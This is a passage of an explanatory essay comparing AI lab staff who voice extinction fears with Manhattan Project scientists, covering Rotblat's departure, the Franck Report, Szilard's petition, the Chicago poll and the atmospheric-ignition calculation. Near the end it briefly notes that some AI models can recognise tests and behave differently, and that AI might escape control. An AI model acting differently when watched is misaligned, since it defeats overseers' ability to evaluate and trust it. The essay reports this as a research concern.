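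Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something similar of some AI executives. Altman's 2015 quip about the end of the world and "great companies" shows no grief or horror, and they guess that he and others hadn't really imagined their own families dying. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, makes a related complaint in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, accusing OpenAI of decisions that would be dangerously misguided if judged by the company's own earlier stated views. Axios suggests a milder reading of the numbers, in which "10%" can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology.

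Mercier's distinction probably fits some laboratory staff, but not all. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, and Carlsmith has organised much of his working life around the danger. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in an October 2025 speech that he was "deeply afraid", and challenged people at the laboratories to reckon publicly with their work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, quotes others who thought no one would publish something so strange-sounding unless they meant it. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that in 2015 this fear could win an executive attention and funding, but Sun found that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. A researcher who admits to the fear now may therefore lose standing.

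### Telling reasons from excuses

People's private lives are poor evidence of whether they believe the warning. A researcher who expects a 10% chance of extinction within ten years can save for old age without hypocrisy, because they also expect a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time. People's behavior is more informative when their stated reason for building AI no longer applies.

Someone who keeps building only because rivals do should support limits that bind their own employer, and should slow down when the rivals do. They should also be able to say when they would stop. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that the right choice. If staff wrote down such conditions in advance, outsiders could later check whether the staff had kept to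 them.

Someone who stays at an AI company for access to its models should be working on safety, and should be willing to do the same research for less pay at an outside institute that had the same models. A pretraining researcher can't easily give this reason. If someone stays because they believe they would just be replaced, they should become less comfortable with that reason as their salary rises, and should reconsider it if many colleagues leave together.

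If frightened staff stay for the money, more of them should leave just after their shares vest, and departures from Anthropic should rise once employees can sell the shares that began trading in November. If they stay for the reasons they give, the date they can sell should matter much less.

Staff can also reduce the doubt themselves by turning down shares. On the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives remained, and he could have removed much of it by declining the shares.

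## Who left the atomic bomb project, who stayed, and why

Most of the scientists who built the atomic bomb joined the project mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany wouldn't, but almost all of the scientists kept working.

General Leslie Groves ran the atomic bomb project, known as the Manhattan Project, for the US Army. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. Another laboratory, at the University of Chicago, worked out how to produce plutonium, one of the two explosives the project used.

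### The fear of a German bomb

Germany had a head start. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment* dates the beginning of the German programme to April 1939, four months before Albert Einstein and the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American one. Until 1942 the Americans mostly thought they were trying to catch up. Germany gave the work lower priority after military setbacks that year, but the Allies couldn't be sure that it had.

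Glenn Seaborg, a chemist at the Chicago laboratory, told the Academy of Achievement that young people who call the bomb a mistake didn't live through the time "when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". The physicist Robert Wilson, a pacifist before the war, recalled in the documentary *Day After Trinity* that he caught a "patriotic fever" and would have done anything necessary to get on with the war.

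Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, took longer to decide. He had seen early in 1939 that a bomb might be possible, and the idea tormented him. That August he visited his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, in Poland and asked what he should do. Wertenstein found no mistake in the physics and left the choice to Rotblat's conscience, but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat told this story to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. The war began two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and his "scruples were finally overcome", he wrote in a memoir abridged in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*.

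Rotblat had settled on deterrence as his reason for building the bomb. He believed Hitler would not dare to use a German bomb if the Allies had one too. Without a German bomb there would be nothing to deter, so he would have no reason to continue.

Late in 1944 Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the armies through Europe, found proof that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, told an army major how wonderful it was that the Allies would not have to use theirs. The major replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it". *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) recounts this exchange and adds that the army did not share the Alsos findings with Los Alamos, although most scientists there came to understand the conclusion. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any remaining doubt.

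### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat published his memoir, "Leaving the Bomb Project", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985, and the Nuclear Museum reprints part of it as *Rotblat Account*. He came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with a British team and stayed with its leader, James Chadwick. In March, Groves came to dinner and said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but he felt that Groves was betraying an ally, because thousands of Russians were dying every day while they tied down the German army.

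Rotblat reported the remark in different ways. In his memoir he wrote "the real purpose", but admitted that these may not be the exact words. In the interview with Sherwin, he remembered Groves calling it one purpose of the project, a much weaker claim. Lamperti quotes a version with "the whole purpose". The gist is still believable, because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge.

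The dinner shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for about another eight months. He often talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who worried about a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat could also see how much money and labour even the Americans needed to build the bomb, which made a German one look unlikely. He kept working in case the Germans found a short cut. He told Sherwin that in October Chadwick passed on intelligence that the Germans weren't working on a bomb at all, and he decided to leave.

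When Chadwick took Rotblat's request to leave to the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, he was shown a thick file containing an allegation that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed Rotblat to Santa Fe, where he visited a young woman who, he said, was in distress and needed help. He had Chadwick's permission for the visits, but they broke a security rule. The agents had also given dates for conversations that Rotblat could show never took place, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless.

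The chief still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, Tola, whom the war had trapped in Poland. He was worried about her, but he had given Chadwick a different reason for leaving. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

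The order explains his silence during the war, but not his silence for the forty years after it. He told Sherwin that for a long time he hadn't wanted to talk about it. He wrote the article only after the *Bulletin*'s editors asked him to and one of them, the physicist John Holdren, pressed him.

Rotblat's memoir also lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others wanted to put off that debate until Japan had surrendered, because they thought a bomb that ended the war quickly would save many American lives. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was no longer a danger, but feared that taking a stand alone would hurt their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social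 conscience. Most scientists, he wrote, "were not bothered by moral scruples" and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Rotblat's claim that the majority were not bothered by moral scruples is the weakest part of his list. Once he had announced that he was leaving, he could not discuss the question with anyone at Los Alamos, and a colleague who never mentioned scruples to him may still have had some.

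### Whether he was the only one

In *Retrospective*, an obituary for *Science*, Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail. Many other writers have repeated this claim, which may well be true, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Rotblat may not have left only for reasons of conscience. His biographer, Andrew Brown, has argued that his superiors pushed him out, as Wellerstein (2012) reports in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had refused to become a British citizen, and Groves had let him join the project as an exception. By December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over some French scientists on the project, who wanted to go home and see their former chief, a known communist. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing everyone who wasn't British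 from his team.

If Rotblat's dates are right, that quarrel came too late to prompt his request, though it may have made Chadwick more willing to grant it. But the October date rests on his memory. Sherwin questioned it during the interview because he knew of no firm intelligence about the German programme before the Alsos findings. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, commented under Wellerstein's article that Groves himself was not convinced until about the beginning of December.

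Rotblat also warned in the memoir that he had left out personal matters, and that this "does not mean that they are unimportant". The most obvious was his wife, Tola, who did not survive the war. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive (2013)* finds that his papers contradict parts of his account, but still describes him as the only scientist to walk out. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than the memoir's account but "no less noble". That seems fair, since Rotblat could have left for reasons of conscience and also wanted to find his wife.

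Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project for reasons of conscience, but there may have been others. Almost everyone who knew about his departure thought he had left for family reasons, and if he had died in 1984, historians might not have counted anyone. Anyone else who left for reasons of conscience but gave a polite excuse and never wrote a memoir would be missing from the count.

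Other physicists refused to join the project. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography, names Max Born and Lise Meitner, who would have nothing to do with it. Isidor Rabi is a less clear example, because he turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director of Los Alamos in order to keep developing radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "I'm very serious about this war," he said, according to Lamperti. "We could lose it with insufficient radar."

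Rabi also refused because his wife didn't want to move and because he had hated bombing since he saw pictures of a Japanese air raid on Shanghai in the early 1930s. A bomb, he said, "falls on the just and the unjust". Yet he admitted that he minded less when it fell on Germans. He also visited Los Alamos as a consultant and later accepted that the atomic bombings had helped to end the war quickly. His refusal shows that a leading physicist could turn the job down and keep his colleagues' respect, but not that he thought nobody should do it.

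### Wilson's meeting

Wilson was in his twenties when he brought a group from Princeton to Los Alamos, where he later headed a research division. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described calling a meeting in early 1945 on the "Impact of the Gadget", "gadget" being the laboratory's word for the bomb. Oppenheimer summoned him and warned that he would get into trouble with military intelligence. Wilson replied that it was none of their business and invited Oppenheimer to the meeting.

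About twenty scientists met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the Allies had nearly won the war in Europe. Oppenheimer dominated the meeting. He pointed out that delegates would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. The scientists agreed that it would be bad for the delegates to design the peace without knowing that such a weapon existed. They also suspected that the army would try to keep the bomb secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it dramatically. They left agreeing that they should build the bomb and demonstrate it.

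So they had found a new reason for the work just as the old one was ceasing to apply. Soon the new reason no longer applied either. The San Francisco conference ran from 25 April to 26 June, ending three weeks before the first test, and the delegates went home without hearing about the bomb. Again, nobody at Los Alamos seems to have stopped work as a result.

Wilson's recollections are not quite consistent. In an essay for an anniversary of the test, which Lamperti quotes, he wrote that Germany's defeat had not made him re-examine his part in the project, and that as far as he knew none of his friends had raised the question then. By his 1982 account, twenty of them had discussed almost exactly that question a few months earlier. Perhaps the meeting had settled the matter for them and they saw no need to reopen it in May, or perhaps he misremembered one of the two occasions.

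Wilson said of his work on the bomb, "I'd like to have stopped. I can't understand why I didn't." He said that stopping was "not in the air" and that he didn't know anyone who had done it. But Brown records that Rotblat, who did leave, had worked in Wilson's own cyclotron group, so even Wilson had believed the cover story for Rotblat's departure.

In the second part of the documentary *The Day after Trinity*, Wilson said that the news of Hiroshima made him feel physically sick. His wife remembered that he had celebrated Germany's surrender by throwing dustbins around. He gave up his security clearance after the war and never worked on bombs again. The physicist Hans Bethe said in the same film that he felt fulfilment, then shock, then a conviction that it shouldn't happen again. Oppenheimer's brother Frank thought the work had been justified, but that it would have been good to stop a little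 sooner, perhaps after Germany's surrender.

### Organised dissent in Chicago

In June 1945, before the United States had dropped an atomic bomb, a committee of seven scientists at Chicago put their doubts in a report to the government. The German-born physicist James Franck led the committee, and Seaborg and Szilard were members. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for long, and that it would lose the trust of other nations and start an arms race if it attacked Japan by surprise. The committee wanted the government to demonstrate the weapon first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island.

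The government had asked four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and the head of the Chicago laboratory, Arthur Compton, for advice on using the bomb. On 16 June they reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, claims in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (1983) that only Oppenheimer had really wanted immediate use and that he persuaded the others. Teller had by then been Oppenheimer's opponent for decades, so his claim should be treated with some caution.

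In July Szilard drafted a petition to President Truman. The first version asked him to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". The milder final version, dated 17 July, asked him not to use them unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard. Truman did not see it before the bombing because it went through Groves, who held on to it.

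In a covering letter, which Teller reprints, Szilard wrote that it mattered for scientists to go on record even if the chance of influencing events was small. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not risking their lives to protest against their government's crimes, and that the scientists themselves risked only their superiors' displeasure.

The best evidence of how widespread the doubts were is a poll that Compton had the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, carry out on 12 July. Daniels asked 150 of the Chicago scientists to choose one of five options:

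| What to do with the bomb | Scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in whatever way would most effectively bring a quick surrender at the least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
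| Make no military use of it, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also the vaguest. It could mean a blast over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base full of people. So the share who objected to attacking a city straight away is between 39%, if everyone who chose that answer would have accepted a city as the target, and 85%, if none of them would.

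The poll also shows that the objections were limited. Of those polled, 87% chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed full use of the bomb if Japan held out. Only 13% opposed any use of it in the war.

Teller gives the simplest explanation for why so much of this happened in Chicago. The laboratory there had finished its main job months earlier, so its scientists had time to think about politics and morals, while those at Los Alamos were rushing to prepare for their first test. Individual scientists mattered too. Franck had joined in 1942 on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to a senior government official if the Americans built it first. He had decided in advance when he would speak up, much as Rotblat had relied on his belief in deterrence to decide when to leave.

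Some scientists at Los Alamos heard about the argument from Wilson, who went to Chicago about once a month to carry technical information and told people at each laboratory what the other was discussing. But nobody polled the scientists at Los Alamos, and the petition didn't circulate there, so the lack of signatures is weak evidence of what they thought.

### What kept people working

Szilard sent his petition to Teller and asked him to circulate it. By Teller's account, he was inclined to sign but went to Oppenheimer first. Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that wise men in Washington would make the right ones. Teller did not circulate the petition, and he said he mostly felt relieved that he no longer had to act on so hard a question. He learned years later that Oppenheimer had himself been giving political advice.

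Teller's letter to Szilard at the time reads differently. He wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience", and that he had worked on the bomb because "the problems interested me". He added that using it in combat "might even be the best thing", since people would then see that another war would be fatal. He said he would quit if Szilard could convince him that the moral objections were valid, but he doubted that he would start protesting. This doesn't sound like someone about to sign. But Teller expected Oppenheimer to read the letter, and sent him a copy, so he had a reason to make the views in it match Oppenheimer's.

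Both accounts show how much Oppenheimer's opinion mattered. Teller wrote that disappointing him "carried with it a sense of wrongdoing". Wilson said he felt about a foot taller in Oppenheimer's presence. Many of the staff were very young. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who met a number of them after the war, said in the documentary that their time at Los Alamos had been the most marvellous of their lives. A young physicist who quit would have had to leave the best company he had ever known and disappoint a man he revered.

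Secrecy made it hard for people with doubts to find one another. Groves wanted each person to know only his own job. Oppenheimer won scientists more freedom to talk inside Los Alamos, but the army censored the mail and controlled what passed between laboratories. Rotblat mentioned the Groves dinner to one colleague at most, since he considered it private. The army then forbade him to talk about his departure, so people who might have followed his example never learned of it.

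The war gave people a respectable reason to wait. American troops expected to invade Japan, and a physicist who thought the bomb might spare them could reasonably leave the arguments about it for later. But people kept postponing those arguments. Some of the colleagues on Rotblat's list planned to think about the matter after the test, and others after the war, by which time the United States had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

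In a speech on 2 November 1945, soon after he resigned as director, Oppenheimer listed the motives people had given for working on the bomb (republished by Los Alamos as *Farewell, Los Alamos*, 2023). They had feared that the enemy would get it first, a worry that "wore off a little" once victory was certain. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others argued that the world ought to know what was possible and deal with it, or that the United States was where the bomb was least likely to lead to disaster. He said he believed all of these and had probably used them all himself.

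He then set those reasons aside and said the real one was that the work was "an organic necessity". He argued that no scientist could have held back from it, because a scientist believes that it is good to find out how the world works and to give mankind the greatest possible power over it.

Oppenheimer's claim that a scientist cannot stop such work is false as a general law, since Rotblat was a scientist and stopped. It was also a comforting thing to tell people who had just built the bomb, because nobody can blame them for what they couldn't help. It is more convincing as a description of how many of them felt. Rotblat put curiosity first among his colleagues' reasons for staying, and Teller wrote in his letter that he worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. The three men agreed on the pull of curiosity even though they disagreed about nearly everything else to do with nuclear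 weapons.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called "exit", or stay and object, which he called "voice". On the bomb project, voice was far more common. Rotblat's was the only known exit, while those who used voice included the seven members of Franck's committee, the seventy who signed the petition, and the 127 scientists in the Chicago poll who chose something short of the most effective military use. Many of them went on objecting after the war. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* describes how scientists formed groups that later merged into the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of nuclear energy.

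The interviews and memoirs of the 1980s deserve less weight because physicists had good reason after Hiroshima to remember having had qualms, and may have overstated them. The report, the petition and the poll don't have that weakness, because they date from before the bombing. They show that scientists often had sincere reservations and kept working. At least 39% of the Chicago scientists whom Daniels polled in July 1945 objected to bombing a city without warning, but anyone who judged them only by whether they still came to work might have concluded that they had no objection.

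But most of these people objected to how the government might use the bomb and to the arms race that would follow. Few seem to have thought at the time that building it was wrong, and the fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere played no part in their protests. So they are poor examples of people who went on with work they believed should stop. Wilson comes closer, but he said so only years later. The best examples are the unnamed colleagues in Rotblat's memoir who agreed that the project should have ended once Germany was no longer a danger, but stayed to protect their careers.

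## How far the Los Alamos comparison carries over to AI

People who can't understand why frightened researchers keep building AI often look for an explanation in the history of the atomic bomb. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons the bomb's builders gave, and thought they sounded "eerily similar" to what AI developers say now. The comparison is most relevant to the argument that staff who really believed the warnings would have stopped work, which fails if other people have built something they sincerely dreaded.

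### What the wartime cases prove

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, wrote an early technical study of an atomic bomb. They warned that the bomb would probably kill many civilians because the wind would spread radioactive material, and that this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. In the same memorandum they argued that Germany might be developing such a bomb, and that the best reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

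James Chadwick, who later led the British team at Los Alamos, realised in the spring of 1941 that some country was bound to build the bomb. He had "many sleepless nights" and began taking sleeping pills. In 1969 he told an interviewer that he didn't think he had missed a night's dose since. The science writer Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus that Hans Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing", but worked on the idea during the war because he assumed that German scientists had thought of it too.

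Like Carlsmith, these men are counterexamples to the claim that anyone who dreaded a technology would refuse to build it. The Chicago poll is some evidence against the weaker claim that *most* such people would refuse, because historians know of nobody who resigned over the objections it recorded. But the scientists had only 25 days to resign between the poll and Hiroshima, and objecting to one use of a weapon is much milder than expecting it to kill everyone.

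The wartime cases don't show that the AI warnings are true. The physicists who raced to build a bomb before Germany were sincere and understood nuclear physics as well as anyone alive, yet they badly overestimated how close Germany was to having one. The cases also don't show that it is right to stay. Robert Wilson stayed, and decades later he couldn't understand why. A researcher who points out that the physicists stayed too has answered the charge of lying, but still has to explain why staying is a good idea.

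### Where AI staff have less excuse

The war gave physicists a respectable reason to put off their doubts, but AI staff face no such emergency. The 2025 Common Dreams essay *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* argues, "Today, we cannot hide behind the pretext of world war."

Some American officials talk about AI as if the country were at war. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that a US commission on China called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to advanced AI, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the race as "Manhattan Project 2". A researcher who accepts this language may feel something like a wartime duty. That would help explain why someone who is frightened of AI keeps working on it, though it doesn't make the emergency real.

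Secrecy also isolates AI staff less than it isolated Los Alamos physicists who had doubts. AI staff sign confidentiality agreements, but all of them could read Coxon's posts and the July letter. They can also leave more easily. Rotblat needed permission to leave and had to hide his reason, while Coxon worked for two rival laboratories within three years, then left the industry and publicly explained why. Because AI researchers are freer to leave than the physicists were, their staying is somewhat stronger evidence that they either doubt the warning or accept the risk.

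The rivals also differ. In 1942 Allied scientists thought a hostile state was ahead of them, and they couldn't have negotiated a halt with Hitler. Anthropic's rivals include OpenAI, the company its founders left, and the two could at least discuss slowing down together. This weakens the race as a justification for building AI, although an agreement between them wouldn't bind Chinese competitors. It has little bearing on whether the developers' warnings are sincere, because people can fear a race they helped to start.

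The wartime race also had a clear end. Almost everyone kept working after it, so beating Germany can't have been their only reason. The race between AI companies may never end so clearly, so outsiders may never get as good a test of whether the race is the real reason AI staff stay.

### Where staying is easier to explain

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, whereas wartime physicists drew salaries and had no financial stake in the bomb. Shares give even frightened employees a reason to stay, so staying is weaker evidence that they don't believe the warnings. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) recalls meeting a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, given that belief, they answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car".

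It may have been a joke, but Nielsen had already had milder versions of the same conversation several times. He thought people's justifications were sometimes carefully reasoned but all too often "self-serving or self-deceiving". Money can therefore explain how someone could believe the warning and stay, but it also makes that person's reasons for staying less trustworthy.

AI also has uses that the bomb didn't. Spicker, a blogger who studied physics, describes the bomb as an object "whose primary function was destroying things", whereas most uses of language models have nothing to do with weapons. An engineer who fears AI may also expect it to cure diseases. Few people designing the bomb could hope for a comparable benefit from it, beyond ending the war sooner or preventing another.

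The two groups also differ in whose deaths they feared. The army meant to drop the bomb on an enemy, so an American physicist who dreaded it could expect his own children to survive, at least until other countries had bombs too. The extinction that some AI staff warn of would kill their own children as well. But as in Tom's case, an engineer who quit alone would hardly make his own family safer, so staying in the job is less strange than it might seem.

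It is harder to explain how people can live normally with such a fear. Tallarita offers himself as an example: he read Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2015 and has pestered his friends about AI ever since. He finds extinction plausible in theory, yet he admits that the idea "has not affected my life choices in any meaningful way". His admission supports the sceptics a little, because a belief that doesn't change how a person lives is close to what they mean by not really believing something.

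The largest difference is what people expected to happen. Posner writes in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* that the Manhattan Project's scientists had deep concerns about the bomb's destructive effects "almost from the outset". But their wartime protests were about bombing cities and a later arms race, not extinction. The comparison can show that people will go on building something they think has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone only if some wartime scientists thought their own work might end the world. The closest case is the fear that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

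### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller was thinking about a bomb powered by fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. Fusion needs enormous heat, which he hoped to get from an ordinary atomic bomb. But the same heat might also make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and air is mostly nitrogen. If the fusing nitrogen heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction could spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

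Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Compton later recalled deciding that if the danger was real, "these bombs must never be made". He thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The two men agreed to continue the project while physicists worked out how large the risk was.

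Bethe found assumptions in Teller's calculations that Teller couldn't justify. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in 1982. According to Nautilus, Oppenheimer seems to have lost his fear fairly quickly.

The fullest early account of the physics is a report called LA-602, which Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A damp log shows the principle. A match can scorch the log, but the flame dies when the match goes out, because the wood loses heat faster than burning supplies it. Very hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. They give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus, and because air is transparent to it, most of this radiation escapes without heating the air nearby. So the three physicists compared two rates:

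safety factor = energy lost as radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

A fire can spread only if this number falls below 1. When the physicists were unsure of a value, they chose one that made disaster look more likely. For example, they assumed nitrogen nuclei would fuse every time they collided hard enough, and that each fusion would release about as much energy as it plausibly could.

Even then, the safety factor never fell below 1. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures and reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. To start such a fire, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature. The bomb in the first test, Trinity, had roughly a hundred-millionth of the energy needed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's summary, which concluded that only bombs that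 "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration" could reach such temperatures.

LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. The physicists had probably used similar reasoning before the test, but they knew less then. In October 1945 Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity because their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier test sound riskier. Still, LA-602 ended by calling further work on the question "highly desirable".

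James Conant, one of the project's leaders, watched the test. The flash was so bright and lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility people had been joking about a few minutes earlier.

### The three-in-a-million limit

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the physicists' estimate was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth as large.

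Bethe denied that such a limit had ever existed. After the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated Buck's story in 1975, Bethe replied that she had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote that there had been "no chance whatever" of a catastrophe, as quoted in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Livermore Laboratory's *LLL Comments on "The Ultimate Catastrophe"* (1975), a letter from the American weapons laboratory to a government official, says that scientists had examined the question several times and always reached the same conclusion. Ball doubts that much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

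Bethe was probably right about the limit. The calculation in LA-602 produces a ratio of energies. Turning that ratio into a probability would have required an estimate of the chance that the physics was wrong, and nobody seems to have written one down. But Bethe's later certainty makes the original worry look sillier than it was. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) had called the public's concern "very well taken" and said that scientists needed to examine it in great detail.

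Comparing Hubinger's 10% with the Los Alamos limit of three in a million is a weak basis for criticising AI developers, because the limit probably never existed and Hubinger didn't calculate the 10%. As probabilities, the 10% is more than 33,000 times as large. A three-in-a-million risk to the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

### Why nobody can do the same sum for superintelligence

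The physicists could rule out the fire because they knew what would have to happen for it to spread, and they understood the forces involved. They could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still find that it wouldn't spread. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that burning an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as real oceans contain.

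No comparable calculation exists for superintelligence. Nobody has an equation that predicts which goals a system will have after training, or a complete list of the ways it could escape control. Forecasts can range from disaster, under the most dangerous assumption about every unknown, to no harm under the safest assumptions. Axios describes people who offer p(doom) figures as "just giving you their gut feeling".

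Tests also help less with AI. Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, a problem the physicists didn't have with nitrogen. The physicists also knew when they needed an answer, because Trinity was a single explosion on a planned date. AI companies train one model after another, and nobody knows in advance which, if any, would be the first that people couldn't control.

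The lack of a comparable calculation for AI doesn't show that the danger is high. Teller's idea sounded terrifying until Bethe checked it. If someone had asked the physicists that week for the probability of catastrophe, some might have given alarming figures that Bethe's work would soon have made worthless. Perhaps a future discovery will do the same to today's estimates of AI risk, but nobody can count on that.

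A warning from Percy Bridgman is closer to the present situation. Bridgman, who won a Nobel prize for research on high pressures, worried in March 1946 that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that nobody had enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory". Nuclear physicists could answer him with calculations, which nobody can yet do for a person with the same worry about AI.

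The Los Alamos scientists who tested the atomic bomb had good reason to think it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nobody at Los Alamos is known to have gone ahead while believing the risk of extinction was as high as 10%, so the test isn't a precedent for AI staff who believe that and keep building. It does make their sincerity easier to believe, since it shows that people can dread what they're building and still work hard on it.

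### What people make of the comparison now

Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, used the ignition story in a comment on July's letter. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but "chose to run a test detonation anyways", and he feared that competition with China would push AI developers into similar recklessness. His history is wrong, because the worry was about nitrogen and the physicists checked the risk before the test, even though they were racing Hitler. Zhao's fear of an arms race may still be justified, but the ignition story is a poor argument for it.

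In Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies how deep learning works, uses the history of the bomb to argue that AI researchers should be willing to refuse work, with Rotblat and Lise Meitner as models. Cooper quotes Rotblat's remark that such work "becomes an addiction" and thinks it describes AI research today. Cooper also praises modern examples, such as people who left AI companies over copyright and Google staff who protested against a military contract. These examples show that AI researchers can refuse work on principle, but they don't show that fear of extinction would lead them to do so.

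Spicker draws the more moderate lesson that researchers should study the ethics of a technology while building it, when the important decisions are still open. He defends Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses of its models on those grounds. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) likewise concludes that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a corresponding responsibility. The events of 1945 support the claim about responsibility better than the claim about influence, since neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition stopped the bombing.

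Critics of the industry use the comparison differently. Newport thinks Hubinger and Marks have effectively admitted to building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction. That description fits the scale of their fear, but a weapon's makers intend somebody to use it, while Hubinger mainly fears losing control of AI.

Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a dangerous model. The cases differ after that because a company may give its model to millions of people, some of whom will try to misuse it, while no government gives nuclear weapons to the public.

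Ball (2026), who debunked the ignition story, is also sceptical of the AI warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists assumed the people making the technology "surely" know best. At Los Alamos, the people making the bomb did know best about the risk to the atmosphere. Bethe discounted the danger almost at once, while Buck and Dudley kept the story alive for decades. But Bethe relied on well-tested physics, and his colleagues could check his calculations.

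## Whether people inside the laboratories are in a position to know

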